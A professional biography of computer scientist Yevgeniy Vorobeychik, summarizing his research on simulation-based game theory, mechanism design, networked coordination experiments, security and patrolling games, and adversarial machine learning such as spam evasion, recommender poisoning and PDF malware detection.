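# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik: A Professional Biography

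## Doctoral work at Michigan: studying games through simulation (2002–2008)

Yevgeniy (Eugene) Vorobeychik is a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis. He uses game theory and optimization to study systems that people or programs may try to manipulate, including auctions, machine-learning models and collections of medical data.

Vorobeychik earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Northwestern University in 2002, then a master's (2004) and a doctorate (2008) in computer science and engineering at the University of Michigan. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania from 2008 to 2010, a principal research scientist at Sandia National Laboratories from 2010 to 2013, and an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University from 2013 to 2018, when he moved to his present university, Washington University in St. Louis. His faculty profile there,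 *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*, gives these dates. Michael Wellman, a Michigan computer scientist whose research combines artificial intelligence and economics, supervised the doctorate, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, PhD*. Vorobeychik also held a National Science Foundation fellowship for interdisciplinary research at Michigan, according to SoS-VO's *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*, a profile on a site for security researchers.

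A few definitions run through everything that follows. A game is a model of several decision makers in which each one's payoff depends on what all of them do. A profile is a full set of choices, one strategy per player. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy alone. Regret measures how far a profile falls short of that: it is the most that any player could gain by changing strategy alone. In symbols, the regret of a profile s is

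ε(s) = max over players i and strategies a of [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)],

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ stands for what everyone else does. Regret is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game, such as an auction, so that self-interested play leads to a desired outcome. It resembles a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. An auction designer acts as the leader by setting the rules before the bidders arrive. In the security games of Vorobeychik's later work, the leader is a defender.

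### Games that exist only as simulators

Textbook game theory starts from a table of payoffs or a formula for them, but many markets have neither. A researcher can program the market, run trading software in it and see who makes money, but cannot write down the payoffs for each combination of strategies. Wellman's group worked on this problem for two decades under the name empirical game-theoretic analysis. The analyst runs a simulator, builds a model of the game from the results and then solves the model (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, 2024).

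Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, formally defined a simulation-based game as a set of players, their strategy sets and an oracle. Given a strategy profile, the oracle returns a noisy sample of every player's payoffs that is correct on average. Averaging many samples gives an estimate of the expected payoffs.

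Suppose two firms assemble computers, and each must buy its parts either early or late. If both wait, each earns 6. If only one buys early, it earns 7 and its rival earns 2. If both buy early, each earns 3. When both wait, either firm could go from 6 to 7 by buying early, so the regret is 1 and the profile is not an equilibrium. When both buy early, a firm that switched would drop from 3 to 2, so the regret is zero. This is the only equilibrium, even though both firms would earn more if both waited.

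Now hide those payoffs behind a simulator. Each run returns the correct payoff plus noise with a standard deviation of 4, and the analyst can afford four runs of each case. The averages might come out like this:

| A firm's choice | Rival's choice | True payoff | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Late | 6 | 6.3 |
| Early | Late | 7 | 5.5 |
| Late | Early | 2 | 3.4 |
| Early | Early | 3 | 2.8 |

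Waiting has the higher average payoff in the simulations whatever the rival does, so the analyst wrongly concludes that both firms will wait, with an estimated regret of zero. An average of four runs has a standard error of 2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.8, while the true gap is only 1. If the noise is normally distributed, each comparison favors the wrong action about 36% of the time. With a hundred runs per case, this happens about 4% of the time.

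Running four cases a hundred times takes little computation. But the number of profiles grows very fast with the number of players and strategies, and when a strategy is a real number, like a bid, there are infinitely many profiles.

### Fitting the payoffs, or searching for the equilibrium

One solution is to assume that similar profiles have similar payoffs. Vorobeychik, Wellman and Satinder Singh, another Michigan computer scientist, took this approach in *Learning payoff functions in infinite games* (2007), which extends their 2005 conference paper. They treated the problem as ordinary regression. They sampled some profiles, fitted a function to the payoffs, and solved the fitted game.

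In a convenient version the fitted payoff is quadratic in a player's own strategy s, with coefficients a₁ on s and a₂ on s², plus an interaction term c·s·φ, where φ is the sum of the other players' strategies. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the player's best response. Requiring all m players to choose the same strategy then gives

s = −a₁ / (2a₂ + (m − 1)c),

which is a maximum for each player as long as a₂ is negative and the answer lies inside the permitted range. The team did not grade a fit by how well it predicted payoffs. They took the equilibrium of the fitted game and computed its regret in the true game, because the aim was to find out how to play.

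Their easy test was a first-price auction with two bidders. Each bidder's value for the good is uniform between 0 and 1, and each bids a fixed fraction of it. The equilibrium, known from theory, is to bid half. With fewer than 20 sampled strategies, the quadratic fit led to lower regret than solving the game over the sampled strategies alone. Third- and fourth-degree polynomials did worse because they overfitted. Every method did extremely poorly when the team added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is large for a game whose expected payoffs never exceed one half.

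The hard test was a game with no known solution, in which five programs bid in simultaneous auctions for time slots to finish their jobs. Each program's strategy was a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of the price of a slot it was already winning it counted as money still to be spent. With 21 possible values, there were 53,130 distinct profiles. Using data on only five of the values, the quadratic fit gave an equilibrium at 0.876, with a regret of 0.0027. Solving the game directly over the same five values gave a mixture of the nearby values 0.85 and 0.9, but its regret was 0.0238, almost nine times as high.

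To establish that, the team used evaluation data with 2.5 million samples per profile, or about 133 billion in all. They also found that mean squared error on held-out data worked better than regret for choosing among fitted models, even though regret was the measure they used to evaluate results.

In their 2008 paper, Vorobeychik and Wellman replaced the fitted function with a search. Their main tool was simulated annealing, a random search that always accepts a better candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one, with probability exp(−loss/t). The "temperature" t falls during the search, so early moves range widely and later ones settle. They nested one such search inside another. The inner search holds everyone else's strategy fixed and looks for the strategy that gives one player the highest payoff. Repeating this for every player yields an estimate of the profile's regret. The outer search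 moves between profiles to find the one with the lowest regret.

They proved that this procedure converges in probability to the lowest regret in the game, and so to a Nash equilibrium if the game has one. The proof requires payoffs to vary continuously with the strategies. Even the small auction above violates this condition at one point, where both bidders bid zero. The proof also requires sampling errors to shrink faster than the temperature, so the number of runs must grow as the search proceeds.

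In their experiments, Vorobeychik and Wellman found that a cruder method, iterated best response, outperformed their convergent algorithm, even though it has guarantees only for a few special classes of games. Iterated best response starts from some profile, finds the best reply to it, adopts that reply and repeats. Most of the test games were simple auctions in which each bidder's private information was a single number, and Vorobeychik and Wellman left open how any of the methods would perform on much more complex games.

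### Choosing the rules

The group had a complex game to study in the Trading Agent Competition, a research tournament for automated traders. From 2003 the tournament included a supply-chain contest in which six programs bought components, assembled personal computers and sold them. Entrants soon noticed that suppliers had the most capacity and the lowest prices on the first day, day 0. Most programs began placing huge orders before any customer had asked for anything, and when demand turned out low they all lost money. In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues wrote that the field was heading for a "self-destructive, mutually unprofitable equilibrium". Michigan's own program, Deep Maize, requested most of the suppliers' capacity at once, which blocked the other programs' orders. A later version of the study, *Strategic Interactions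 in a Supply Chain Game*, reports that this raised profits for the whole field, even the programs whose orders were blocked.

For 2004 the organizers changed the rules to discourage day-0 buying, partly by charging for storage. Programs in the qualifying round still bought just as heavily, so the organizers raised the charge fivefold. Even then, orders based on day-0 requests were 14% higher than in 2003, excluding games in which a program used a blocking strategy.

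Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) asked whether the storage charge had any effect and whether a larger one would have worked. In *Empirical Mechanism Design*, they set this up as a two-stage problem. The designer picks a parameter, here the storage charge. Each value induces a different game among the traders, and the designer should judge that value by the outcomes at the game's equilibria. Christopher Kiekintveld was another of Wellman's doctoral students. The detailed numbers are in a companion paper by Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*.

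The team had all six players run Deep Maize and choose only a multiplier on its day-0 order, from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.3. If the multipliers add up to 3.0, the players should together tie up about a third of all supplier capacity for the entire game. The team looked for a charge that would bring the total below 2.0, though it considered even 2.0 too high. Six interchangeable players with six options make 462 profiles at each level of the charge. The team tried five levels, from 0 to 200% a year, and played 2,670 games over six months, covering roughly a tenth of the profiles.

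At each level they sampled ten random profiles, then repeatedly tested deviations from whichever profile looked most stable. Separately, they fitted payoff functions to the random samples and solved the fitted games. With both methods, estimated early buying fell as the charge rose. But at the charge used in the final round, estimates of total early buying still ranged from about 3.0 to 4.5. Heavy early buying was a rational response to the new rules, and the real entrants bought somewhat more than the high estimate.

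Extending the trend in a straight line suggested that a charge of 320% would bring the total under 2.0. When the team simulated that charge, the total was between 2.7 and 3.3, hardly lower than at 200%, and the programs almost always lost money. The team therefore concluded that no reasonable charge would have worked, since raising it beyond 200% would have made the contest unprofitable for everyone without stopping the behavior.

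The evidence is good but rough. The team treated a profile as stable if no deviation they had sampled gained more than $2.5 million, a large tolerance given that less than $4 million separated the top three programs in the final. The players in the study could also only scale one order up or down. FreeAgent, which won the 2004 final, bought expensive processors on day 0 like everyone else but used its requests for the cheaper components to block its rivals, which the study's players could not do. Deep Maize finished fifth of six, with an average loss of $5.12 million. The finding about storage charges probably holds, since two different methods agreed on the trend and the team tested the extreme case directly, but it concerns a much smaller game than the one the entrants were playing.

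With only five settings, the designer's side of the problem needed no search. Vorobeychik and Reeves (2007), in *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, automated that side as well. Daniel Reeves was by then at Yahoo! Research; Wellman had chaired the committee for his 2005 Michigan dissertation, *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*. Wellman joined them for a second 2007 paper, *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*. The procedure is a loop:

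1. Pick a candidate set of rules.
2. Solve, at least approximately, the game that those rules induce.
3. Score the result against the designer's objective and constraints.
4. Use simulated annealing to choose the next candidate, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

A designer may impose a constraint, such as that no bidder loses by taking part, but a computer cannot check it for infinitely many possible bidders. Vorobeychik and Reeves checked a random sample instead. If 50 sampled bidders all pass, the designer can be 95% confident that the constraint holds for at least 94% of possible bidders.

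One of their examples concerns two people who jointly own something that only one can have, such as roommates who both want the bigger bedroom. Each roommate bids, and the higher bidder gets the room and pays the other h times the winning bid plus k times the losing bid, where the designer chooses h and k. Each roommate's value for the room is uniform between 0 and 1, and the designer wants the winner and the loser to come out as nearly equal as possible on average.

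Economists would usually look for rules under which honest bidding is an equilibrium. They rely on the revelation principle, a standard theorem that such rules can reproduce the outcome of any others, but the theorem assumes that the designer may use any rules at all. Here the designer can choose only h and k, and honest bidding is an equilibrium only when h = 1/3 and k = 0, which leaves the winner ahead by 2/9 on average. With h = 0 and k = 1, the winner pays the loser's bid. Each roommate then bids a third of the room's value to them plus a sixth, which is not honest, but the winner's average lead shrinks to 1/9, the smallest possible for any choice of h and k. Vorobeychik and colleagues worked this out with algebra, then ran the automated search without it. The search reached h = 0 and k = 1 from every starting point they tried.

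They gave no exact optimum for a harder objective, minimizing the expected gap between the two roommates. Their search reduced the expected gap to 0.176, compared with about 0.22 under the honest rules. These results depended on a solver that Reeves and Wellman had built for two-player games with piecewise linear payoffs, so the method could not handle auctions with more bidders.

### The dissertation and its afterlife

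Vorobeychik's dissertation, *Mechanism Design and Analysis Using Simulation-Based Game Models*, was nominated for the 2008 Doctoral Dissertation Award of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It also received an honorable mention for that year's Distinguished Dissertation Award from the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS). Kiekintveld finished a related thesis the same year, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*. *Strategic analysis with simulation-based games* (2009), by Vorobeychik and Wellman, gives simulation researchers an overview of the method, including confidence bounds on estimated equilibria.

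The basic idea predates these papers. Wellman and colleagues trace explicit game models estimated by simulation to William Walsh's 2001 dissertation and credit later Michigan dissertations with developing the method. Their account is partly an insider's history, since Wellman supervised much of the work, but the method spread well beyond Michigan. Researchers at DeepMind used it to evaluate game-playing systems and combined it with deep reinforcement learning in their 2017 framework, PSRO.

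Vorobeychik, Wellman and Singh acknowledged in 2007 that solving a game over a restricted set of strategies guarantees nothing about the full game. PSRO partly addresses this weakness by generating new strategies automatically, but an analyst still has no general assurance that the set includes the important ones.

Other research has tried to reduce the number of simulations needed. In *Empirical Mechanism Design* (2020), Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues returned to the designer's search, modeling the noise in each evaluation to better choose what to evaluate next. The storage-charge study had needed new simulations for every level of the charge. In *Game-Family Learning for Simulation-Based Games*, Gatchel, at Michigan, instead fits one model to a family of related games, so that data from one setting of the rules can inform the others.

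## Penn and Sandia: experiments with people and models of attack (2008–2013)

In 2008 Vorobeychik became a postdoctoral researcher in computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania, where he joined a series of experiments on how groups of people coordinate. In 2010 he moved to Sandia National Laboratories in Livermore, California, which does research for the US Department of Energy, and turned to security research. His Washington University profile gives his Sandia title as principal research scientist, while SoS-VO and Vanderbilt University Medical Center give it as principal member of technical staff. He was nominated for Sandia's Employee Recognition Award for Technical Excellence in 2012.

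### Thirty-six students on a network

Michael Kearns, a Penn computer scientist, had run network experiments since 2005. Each participant sat at a workstation, controlled one point in a network and saw only the choices of neighboring players. *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus* (Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, 2010), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), compared two tasks. In coloring, players had to choose a color that none of their neighbors had chosen, while in consensus everyone had to choose the same color. Kearns and Stephen Judd, also at Penn, designed and ran the experiments, and Vorobeychik helped to analyze the data and write the paper.

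Thirty-six Penn students took part in a single session of several hours. Each earned $2 for a problem only if the whole group solved it within three minutes. The basic network was a chain of six cliques, groups of six players who could all see one another, with one link between each clique and the next. The team then rewired each link inside the cliques with probability q, moving one end to a random player. At q = 0 the cliques stay intact, and at q = 1 the network is close to random, with mostly long-distance links. The team generated three networks at each of six values of q and used every network once for each task.

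The students solved all 18 coloring games and 17 of the 18 consensus games. Rewiring the networks to have more long-distance links made consensus faster but coloring slower.

In the consensus games on clustered networks, each clique quickly agreed internally, and the group soon narrowed nine available colors to two or three. The cliques then spent most of the remaining time in a standoff. Long-distance links help to end it by letting more players see what is happening elsewhere. Coloring needs no global agreement, so a clique can solve most of its problem alone. Long-distance links make that harder, because a player who changes color to fix one conflict may create another far away.

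A simple simulation supports this explanation. When Judd and colleagues programmed each simulated player to pick whichever color caused the fewest immediate conflicts, the same opposite trends appeared. The number of colors may also have contributed, because players in coloring games received only the minimum that their network required. A clique of six needs six colors, but a random network with as many links can usually do with fewer, so rewiring probably changed the number of colors available as well as the links.

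The team also measured influence, for instance by how soon neighbors adopted a player's new color. Because the students changed places between games, the team could separate the effect of the person from the effect of the position. Players had more influence if they changed color less often, but in consensus games, those who held out for a locally unpopular color had less influence. The number of neighbors a player had mattered only slightly.

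A follow-up experiment, published in 2012 but conducted while Vorobeychik was at Penn, let the players build the network themselves. In *Behavioral Experiments on a Network Formation Game*, Kearns, Judd and Vorobeychik gave groups of 36 players one minute to agree unanimously on red or blue. Some players earned more if the group chose red and others if it chose blue, but nobody earned anything without unanimity. Most games began with no links, and players could buy them for between 1 and 25 cents each.

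The groups succeeded in 44% of 171 games, compared with 68% in earlier experiments on the same task in which the researchers had chosen the network. The team tested whether the players had built good networks but run out of time, or had spent so much on links that they refused to compromise. They gave 18 of the finished networks to new players, who could not buy links and in some games played for the original payoffs. These players also did significantly worse than those in the earlier experiments. The test shows that players often built bad networks, but it does not show how bad the typical network was, because the team had deliberately picked networks on which few groups had succeeded.

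The networks' likely weakness was that they depended on a few hubs. In the three networks that the team illustrated, removing the best-connected player broke the network into pieces. Free riding helps explain this. When links were cheap or moderately priced, half the players paid less than a tenth of the total cost. Free riding was also profitable, since the players who bought the most links tended to earn the least.

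### Simulated auctions for keywords

Vorobeychik also continued to work on simulation-based games, now applied to the auctions in which search engines sell advertising space. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword, and the search engine ranks them by

bid × (quality score)^q,

where q, a number from 0 to 1 unrelated to the rewiring probability above, sets how much quality counts. Each advertiser pays the smallest amount per click that would keep its position.

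Under this rule, an advertiser can gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Suppose three advertisers of equal quality value a click at $10, $8 and $3 and bid those amounts. The top position brings 100 clicks and the next brings 80. The first advertiser pays $8 a click and makes $200. If it bid $7 instead, it would drop to second place, pay $3 a click and make $560.

In 2011 slides on this work, Vorobeychik reported that when everyone bids honestly, an advertiser can always more than double its payoff by changing its bid. The estimated equilibrium bids were well below true values when there were few or moderately many bidders, as there are for most keywords. The search engine earned the most by ignoring quality (q = 0) unless competition for the keyword was very strong. In the model, each advertiser bids a fixed fraction of its value, so the results do not cover more elaborate strategies.

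The same simplification worked well in competition. QuakTAC, an automated bidder for the Trading Agent Competition's advertising game, estimated what a click was worth and bid a fixed fraction of it. Vorobeychik chose the fraction by iterated best response, starting from honest bidding, and arrived at about a fifth of the estimated value. QuakTAC finished fourth, 6.78% behind the winner and 1.25% behind third place. The other entrants' bids moved closer to the predicted equilibrium as the tournament went on, which suggests that the prediction was at least partly accurate.

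### One guard and two targets

At Sandia, the players in Vorobeychik's models became defenders and attackers. In a security game, a defender allocates limited protection and an attacker then picks a target. Suppose the defender has one guard for two targets, worth 2 and 1 to the attacker, who gains nothing by attacking a guarded target. If the guard always stands at the same target, the attacker picks the other, gaining 1 if the first is guarded and 2 if the second is.

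The guard can do better by being unpredictable. If the guard stands at the first target with probability p, the attacker expects 2(1 − p) from attacking it and p from attacking the other. The guard minimizes the attacker's best expected payoff by making the two equal, at p = 2/3. The attacker then expects only 2/3 from either target, even knowing p, as long as the guard's position on the day stays secret.

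By 2012 such calculations were helping to schedule security at Los Angeles International Airport, air marshals on US flights and Coast Guard patrols (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012, *Adversarial Patrolling Games*). Milind Tambe, then at the University of Southern California with Bo An, led much of that applied work.

Real attackers do not know the defender's exact probabilities and may choose badly. In the example, this cannot hurt the defender if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, because with p = 2/3 the expected loss is 2/3 whichever target the attacker picks. But the defender might be able to do better. An attacker who has seen nothing and assumes that the guard is equally likely to be at either target will attack the first. A defender sure of this could keep the guard there and lose nothing, but would lose 1 if the attacker had been watching.

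Vorobeychik, An, Tambe and others addressed this problem in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012). Their attacker starts with a belief about the defender's strategy, updates it after a limited number of observations and attacks the target that then looks best. This addresses only half of the objection, because the attacker still reasons perfectly. When the two sides value targets differently, an attacker who makes mistakes can do the defender more harm than the model predicts.

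### When one breach spreads

Most fast methods for security games treated targets as independent, but a breach of one computer may lead to a breach of the next. In 2012 Letchford and Vorobeychik, in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, added such connections. Joshua Letchford was at Duke University. The inputs to their model are the worth of each asset, the available security settings with their costs and effectiveness, and a network that gives the probability that a breach spreads along each link. The expected loss from a successful attack on asset t is

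L(t) = Σᵤ wᵤ · P(u fails, given a breach of t),

where wᵤ is the worth of asset u. If a workstation worth 1 has a link to a database worth 10, and breaches spread along it half the time, then a breach of the workstation costs 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

In principle, the defender would have to consider every combination of settings across the network. Letchford and Vorobeychik avoided this by assuming that security settings stop only attacks from outside, so once an attacker is in, the breach spreads regardless of how well the other assets are protected. The loss from attacking an asset then depends only on that asset's own setting. They estimated these losses by simulating many breaches, then solved one linear program per target. Each program finds the best randomized protection under which that target is the attacker's best choice, and the defender uses the best solution.

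The whole computation took less than an hour on a map of the internet with 6,474 networks and 13,233 links. Its solution led to much smaller losses than protecting the best-connected assets first. In tests on smaller random networks, it also did much better than treating assets as independent.

Earlier researchers had found that networks with a few big hubs are especially vulnerable to deliberate attack. Using their method, Letchford and Vorobeychik found almost no difference between these and more evenly connected random networks until protection became very expensive, because a sensible defender protects the hubs. Their central assumption suits an organization that guards little besides its perimeter, but not one that keeps its machines isolated from one another. When breaches spread easily, a 1% error rate in the map of which assets are connected left the defender much more exposed.

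This work was part of a project in Sandia's Early Career R&D Program. Vorobeychik, Letchford and Armstrong described the project in *Simulation-Based Strategic Analysis of Complex Security Scenarios*.

### Patrols in plain sight

In the guard example, the attacker never sees where the guard is today. Anyone near a harbor can see a Coast Guard boat, though, so in their patrolling model Vorobeychik and colleagues let the attacker observe the patrol's current position as well as know its probabilities. The inputs are the values of the targets, a map of the moves that the patrol can make, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 that measures the attacker's patience. At each step the attacker either strikes or waits, and a gain one step later is worth δ times as much. If an attack on a covered target earns nothing, the attacker's expected gain when the patrol is at i is

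vᵢ = max{ maxⱼ (1 − πᵢⱼ)Uⱼ , δ Σⱼ πᵢⱼvⱼ },

where Uⱼ is the value of target j and πᵢⱼ is the probability that the patrol moves from i to j. The first term is the value of striking now and the second is the value of waiting. The defender chooses the probabilities π to make the attacker's gain as small as possible. This is a nonlinear problem because π multiplies v, which itself depends on π.

*Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games*, by Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, shows how much a defender can lose by misjudging an attacker's patience. In its example, the two most valuable targets in a harbor are each worth 1, and the patrol boat cannot go directly from one to the other. An infinitely patient attacker waits until the boat is at one target and strikes the other, so no patrol does better than staying at base. Against a less patient attacker, with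 δ = 0.5, staying at base still loses 1, but sending the boat to each of the two targets half the time cuts the loss to 1/2. When the two sides had directly opposed interests, the paper's solver handled 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds. Vorobeychik was at Vanderbilt by the time the paper appeared.

Vorobeychik and Satinder Singh studied a broader class of games in which the two sides may also differ in patience or in attitude to risk. At first they thought they had proved that the defender never needs more than a policy based only on the current state. They withdrew this false theorem in Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, and credited the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer with a counterexample. In that game, the attacker can take a tiny gain that causes the defender a large loss. The defender can deter this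 by threatening to punish the attacker at the next step, but only with a policy that depends on what the attacker did.

Their algorithms still find good policies among those without memory. The exact program was slow, so they allowed only a few values for each probability, which turned it into a mixed-integer linear program. On random games with five states, this cut the average time from 375 seconds to about 5. The linear program even found better policies, because the solver for the exact version often stopped at poor ones.

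The later patrolling paper also measured how much the defender benefits from considering more of its past moves. With ten targets and attacks that took three steps, the attacker's expected gain was 0.52 when the defender considered only its latest move, 0.48 with two moves and 0.47 with three. Computing time rose from 0.3 seconds to 7 seconds and then to 22 minutes.

### Blocking an attack plan

Breaking into a computer system usually takes several steps. An intruder might forge an ID card, enter a building, start a machine from a disc and then copy a database. A defender who blocks one step must expect the intruder to look for another route. *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (2013), by Letchford and Vorobeychik, models the attacker as a planning program. The inputs are the attacker's starting capabilities and goals, the possible actions, and the defender's countermeasures. Each action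 has a cost, requirements and effects, and each countermeasure has a cost and blocks certain actions.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of actions, and the authors proved the problem PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their method therefore starts with an empty list of attack plans and adds to it as needed. It picks the best countermeasures against the listed plans, then uses a planner to find the attacker's best response. If that response is better for the attacker than every listed plan, the method adds it to the list and picks countermeasures again. When no better response exists, the countermeasures are optimal.

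They tested the method on 20 problems from a 2006 planning competition, with 46 to 490 possible actions. Using a fast heuristic planner for most rounds, they solved 19 of the 20 in 10 to 100 seconds. A simpler method, which blocks the attacker's goals one at a time, came close to the best result and needed about a tenth of the memory on the larger problems.

The defender may not know the attacker's capabilities, so Letchford and Vorobeychik also allowed for several types of attacker. On three of four small test problems, planning against one merged type worked nearly as well as planning against all nine types. Allowing actions to have uncertain outcomes in general made the problem much harder to solve, and that version ran out of memory beyond 16 possible actions. The defender also had to commit to fixed countermeasures, without the randomization that helped the guard in the two-target example.

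An NSF CAREER project at Vanderbilt later extended this research. In *Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs*, Panda and Vorobeychik found a more compact way to represent uncertain outcomes. Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) used the approach in *Plan Interdiction Games* to decide which software flaws to patch first, and found that patching relatively few could greatly reduce a network's risk.

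## Vanderbilt: machine learning under attack and the sharing of health data (2013–2018)

Vorobeychik joined Vanderbilt University's School of Engineering in 2013 as an assistant professor of computer science and computer engineering. The Computational Economics Research Lab's *Publications* page, which lists the group's work up to 2017, includes many more papers on security games. It also shows the group turning to two newer subjects, attempts to fool machine-learning models and the risk that someone could trace medical data back to patients.

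Adversarial machine learning studies learning systems whose inputs or training data someone might manipulate. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, such as when a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the resulting model doesn't work as intended, such as when a spammer tricks the filter's owner into labeling spam as legitimate mail. Vorobeychik's main collaborator on both was Bo Li, then at Vanderbilt.

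### Spam that changes its words

A simple spam filter turns each email into a list of features recording whether particular words appear. Designers usually keep only the most informative words, because a filter with too many features can overfit. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik showed in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* that this practice helps spammers. If a filter checks for "money" but its designer has dropped "cash", the spammer can replace "money" with "cash" with almost no effect on the message.

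Earlier models missed this because they measured the spammer's cost by counting changes. In a model that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek proposed in 2005, the cost is

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where x is the email that the spammer would ideally send, x′ is the altered version and aᵢ is the importance of word i. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable words, including synonyms and deliberate misspellings, and made swaps within a group cheaper. Their simulated spammer could try only a few messages on the filter and would accept only so much cost. If no affordable version got through, the spammer sent the original.

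They tested four types of classifier on two collections of email and one of internet advertisements. In the largest test, on emails from the Enron corpus, each round used 3,172 messages for training and 2,000 for testing, and the filters used between 5 and 1,000 words. The error was typically lowest with a moderate number of words when there was no attacker. An attacker raised the best number, and word swaps could make the damage considerably worse.

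Li and Vorobeychik offered two remedies. The simpler one merges each group of interchangeable words into a single feature, so that "money" and "cash" count as the same thing. On the Enron data it often beat specialized game-theoretic methods, but it did relatively poorly on the other email collection. The second remedy treats the filter's designer as the leader in a Stackelberg game, who chooses word weights w to minimize

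α · (loss on legitimate mail) + (1 − α) · (loss on spam after the spammer reacts) + λ‖w‖₁.

The number α sets how much false alarms matter compared with missed spam. The last term, the sum of the absolute weights, favors filters that ignore most words, so the designer no longer has to decide in advance how many words to keep. The solutions used more words when the spammer was stronger. To make the problem manageable, Li and Vorobeychik grouped the spammers into 100 clusters. They also added attacks to the problem only as needed, as Letchford and Vorobeychik had done with attack plans.

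This second method had the lowest error in every comparison, but the tests gave it an advantage because the simulated spammers reacted just as the method assumed they would.

An experiment by Liyiming Ke, Li and Vorobeychik gives some independent support. They asked 265 people, recruited online, to edit a spam message until it passed a filter. According to the abstract on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the security of computer-controlled physical systems, evasion was significantly harder when the filter's features covered more of the message. Adding a little random noise to the filter also made evasion harder, and the participants did not learn to overcome it.

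### Fake users in the ratings

Recommender systems are an easy target for poisoning because anyone can open an account and rate things. A typical system starts with a large table of users' film ratings, most of which are missing. It estimates the missing ratings by assuming that a few underlying factors explain people's tastes.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied an attacker who adds fake users to the table of ratings. The attacker may want to make all the recommendations worse (an availability attack) or to promote or bury particular items (an integrity attack). In either case, the attacker must work out how the fake ratings will change the trained model and therefore its predictions for real users. The team solved this as an optimization problem and tested the results on MovieLens, a public dataset with 20 million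 ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users.

The optimized ratings did more damage than random ones. In the most damaging version, however, the fake users rated films chosen at random, and a simple statistical test could distinguish them from real users. A second version, which imitated real users' habits, did slightly less damage but was not detected by the same test. Better tests might still detect it.

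The attacker in this study knows the system's algorithm and settings, so the results are close to the worst case. Li and colleagues suggested defenses, such as watching for unusual correlations in the data, but did not test them. In 2017 Vorobeychik, Li and two others developed a defense for linear regression, a different kind of model. It has performance guarantees if a few underlying factors explain most of the variation in the inputs.

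### Malicious files that must still work

Defenders often train a model against evasion by simulating attacks, because real ones take much more effort to build. The simulated attacker starts with the features x₀ of a malicious file and looks for new features x that minimize

f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²,

where f(x) is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets the price of each change. The defender adds the results to the training data, labeled as malicious, then retrains the detector and repeats the process.

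This attacker edits numbers, whereas a real one has to edit a file and keep it working. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file bigger, so a real attacker can't add one and shrink the file without making other changes. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. An attacker can add many idle instructions to a file and leave the malicious code intact, but removing one JavaScript tag may disable that code.

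In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether these differences matter. Vorobeychik was the senior member of the team, which presented the final version at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019. They trained PDF malware detectors on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless files, then attacked them with EvadeML, an existing program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF. It runs each new version on an isolated machine to check that it is still malicious.

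Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, use a file's structure, meaning which objects it contains and how they connect. PDFRate uses a file's content and metadata, and the team tested it with numerical features and with yes-or-no features. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on simulated attacks | Simulated attacks with conserved features fixed |
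|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

Simulated attacks were enough to protect PDFRate but left both structure-based detectors vulnerable. The team's remedy, shown in the last column, uses what they call conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. One example is the presence of JavaScript that runs when the file opens. An automatic procedure found only 8 conserved features among SL2013's 6,087 and 7 among Hidost's 961. The team then repeated the simulated attacks but kept xᵢ at its original value for every conserved feature i.

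This raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. It also restored much of the accuracy on ordinary files lost to the first round of simulated attacks. The likely reason is that an unrestricted attacker can erase signs that every working attack must contain. The detector then trains on malicious examples that could not exist and learns to give those signs less weight.

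Ordinary statistical methods do not pick out these conserved features. When the team used a standard method to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Conserved features alone are also not enough for a detector. A detector that used only them stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of malicious files even when tuned to flag 4% of harmless ones.

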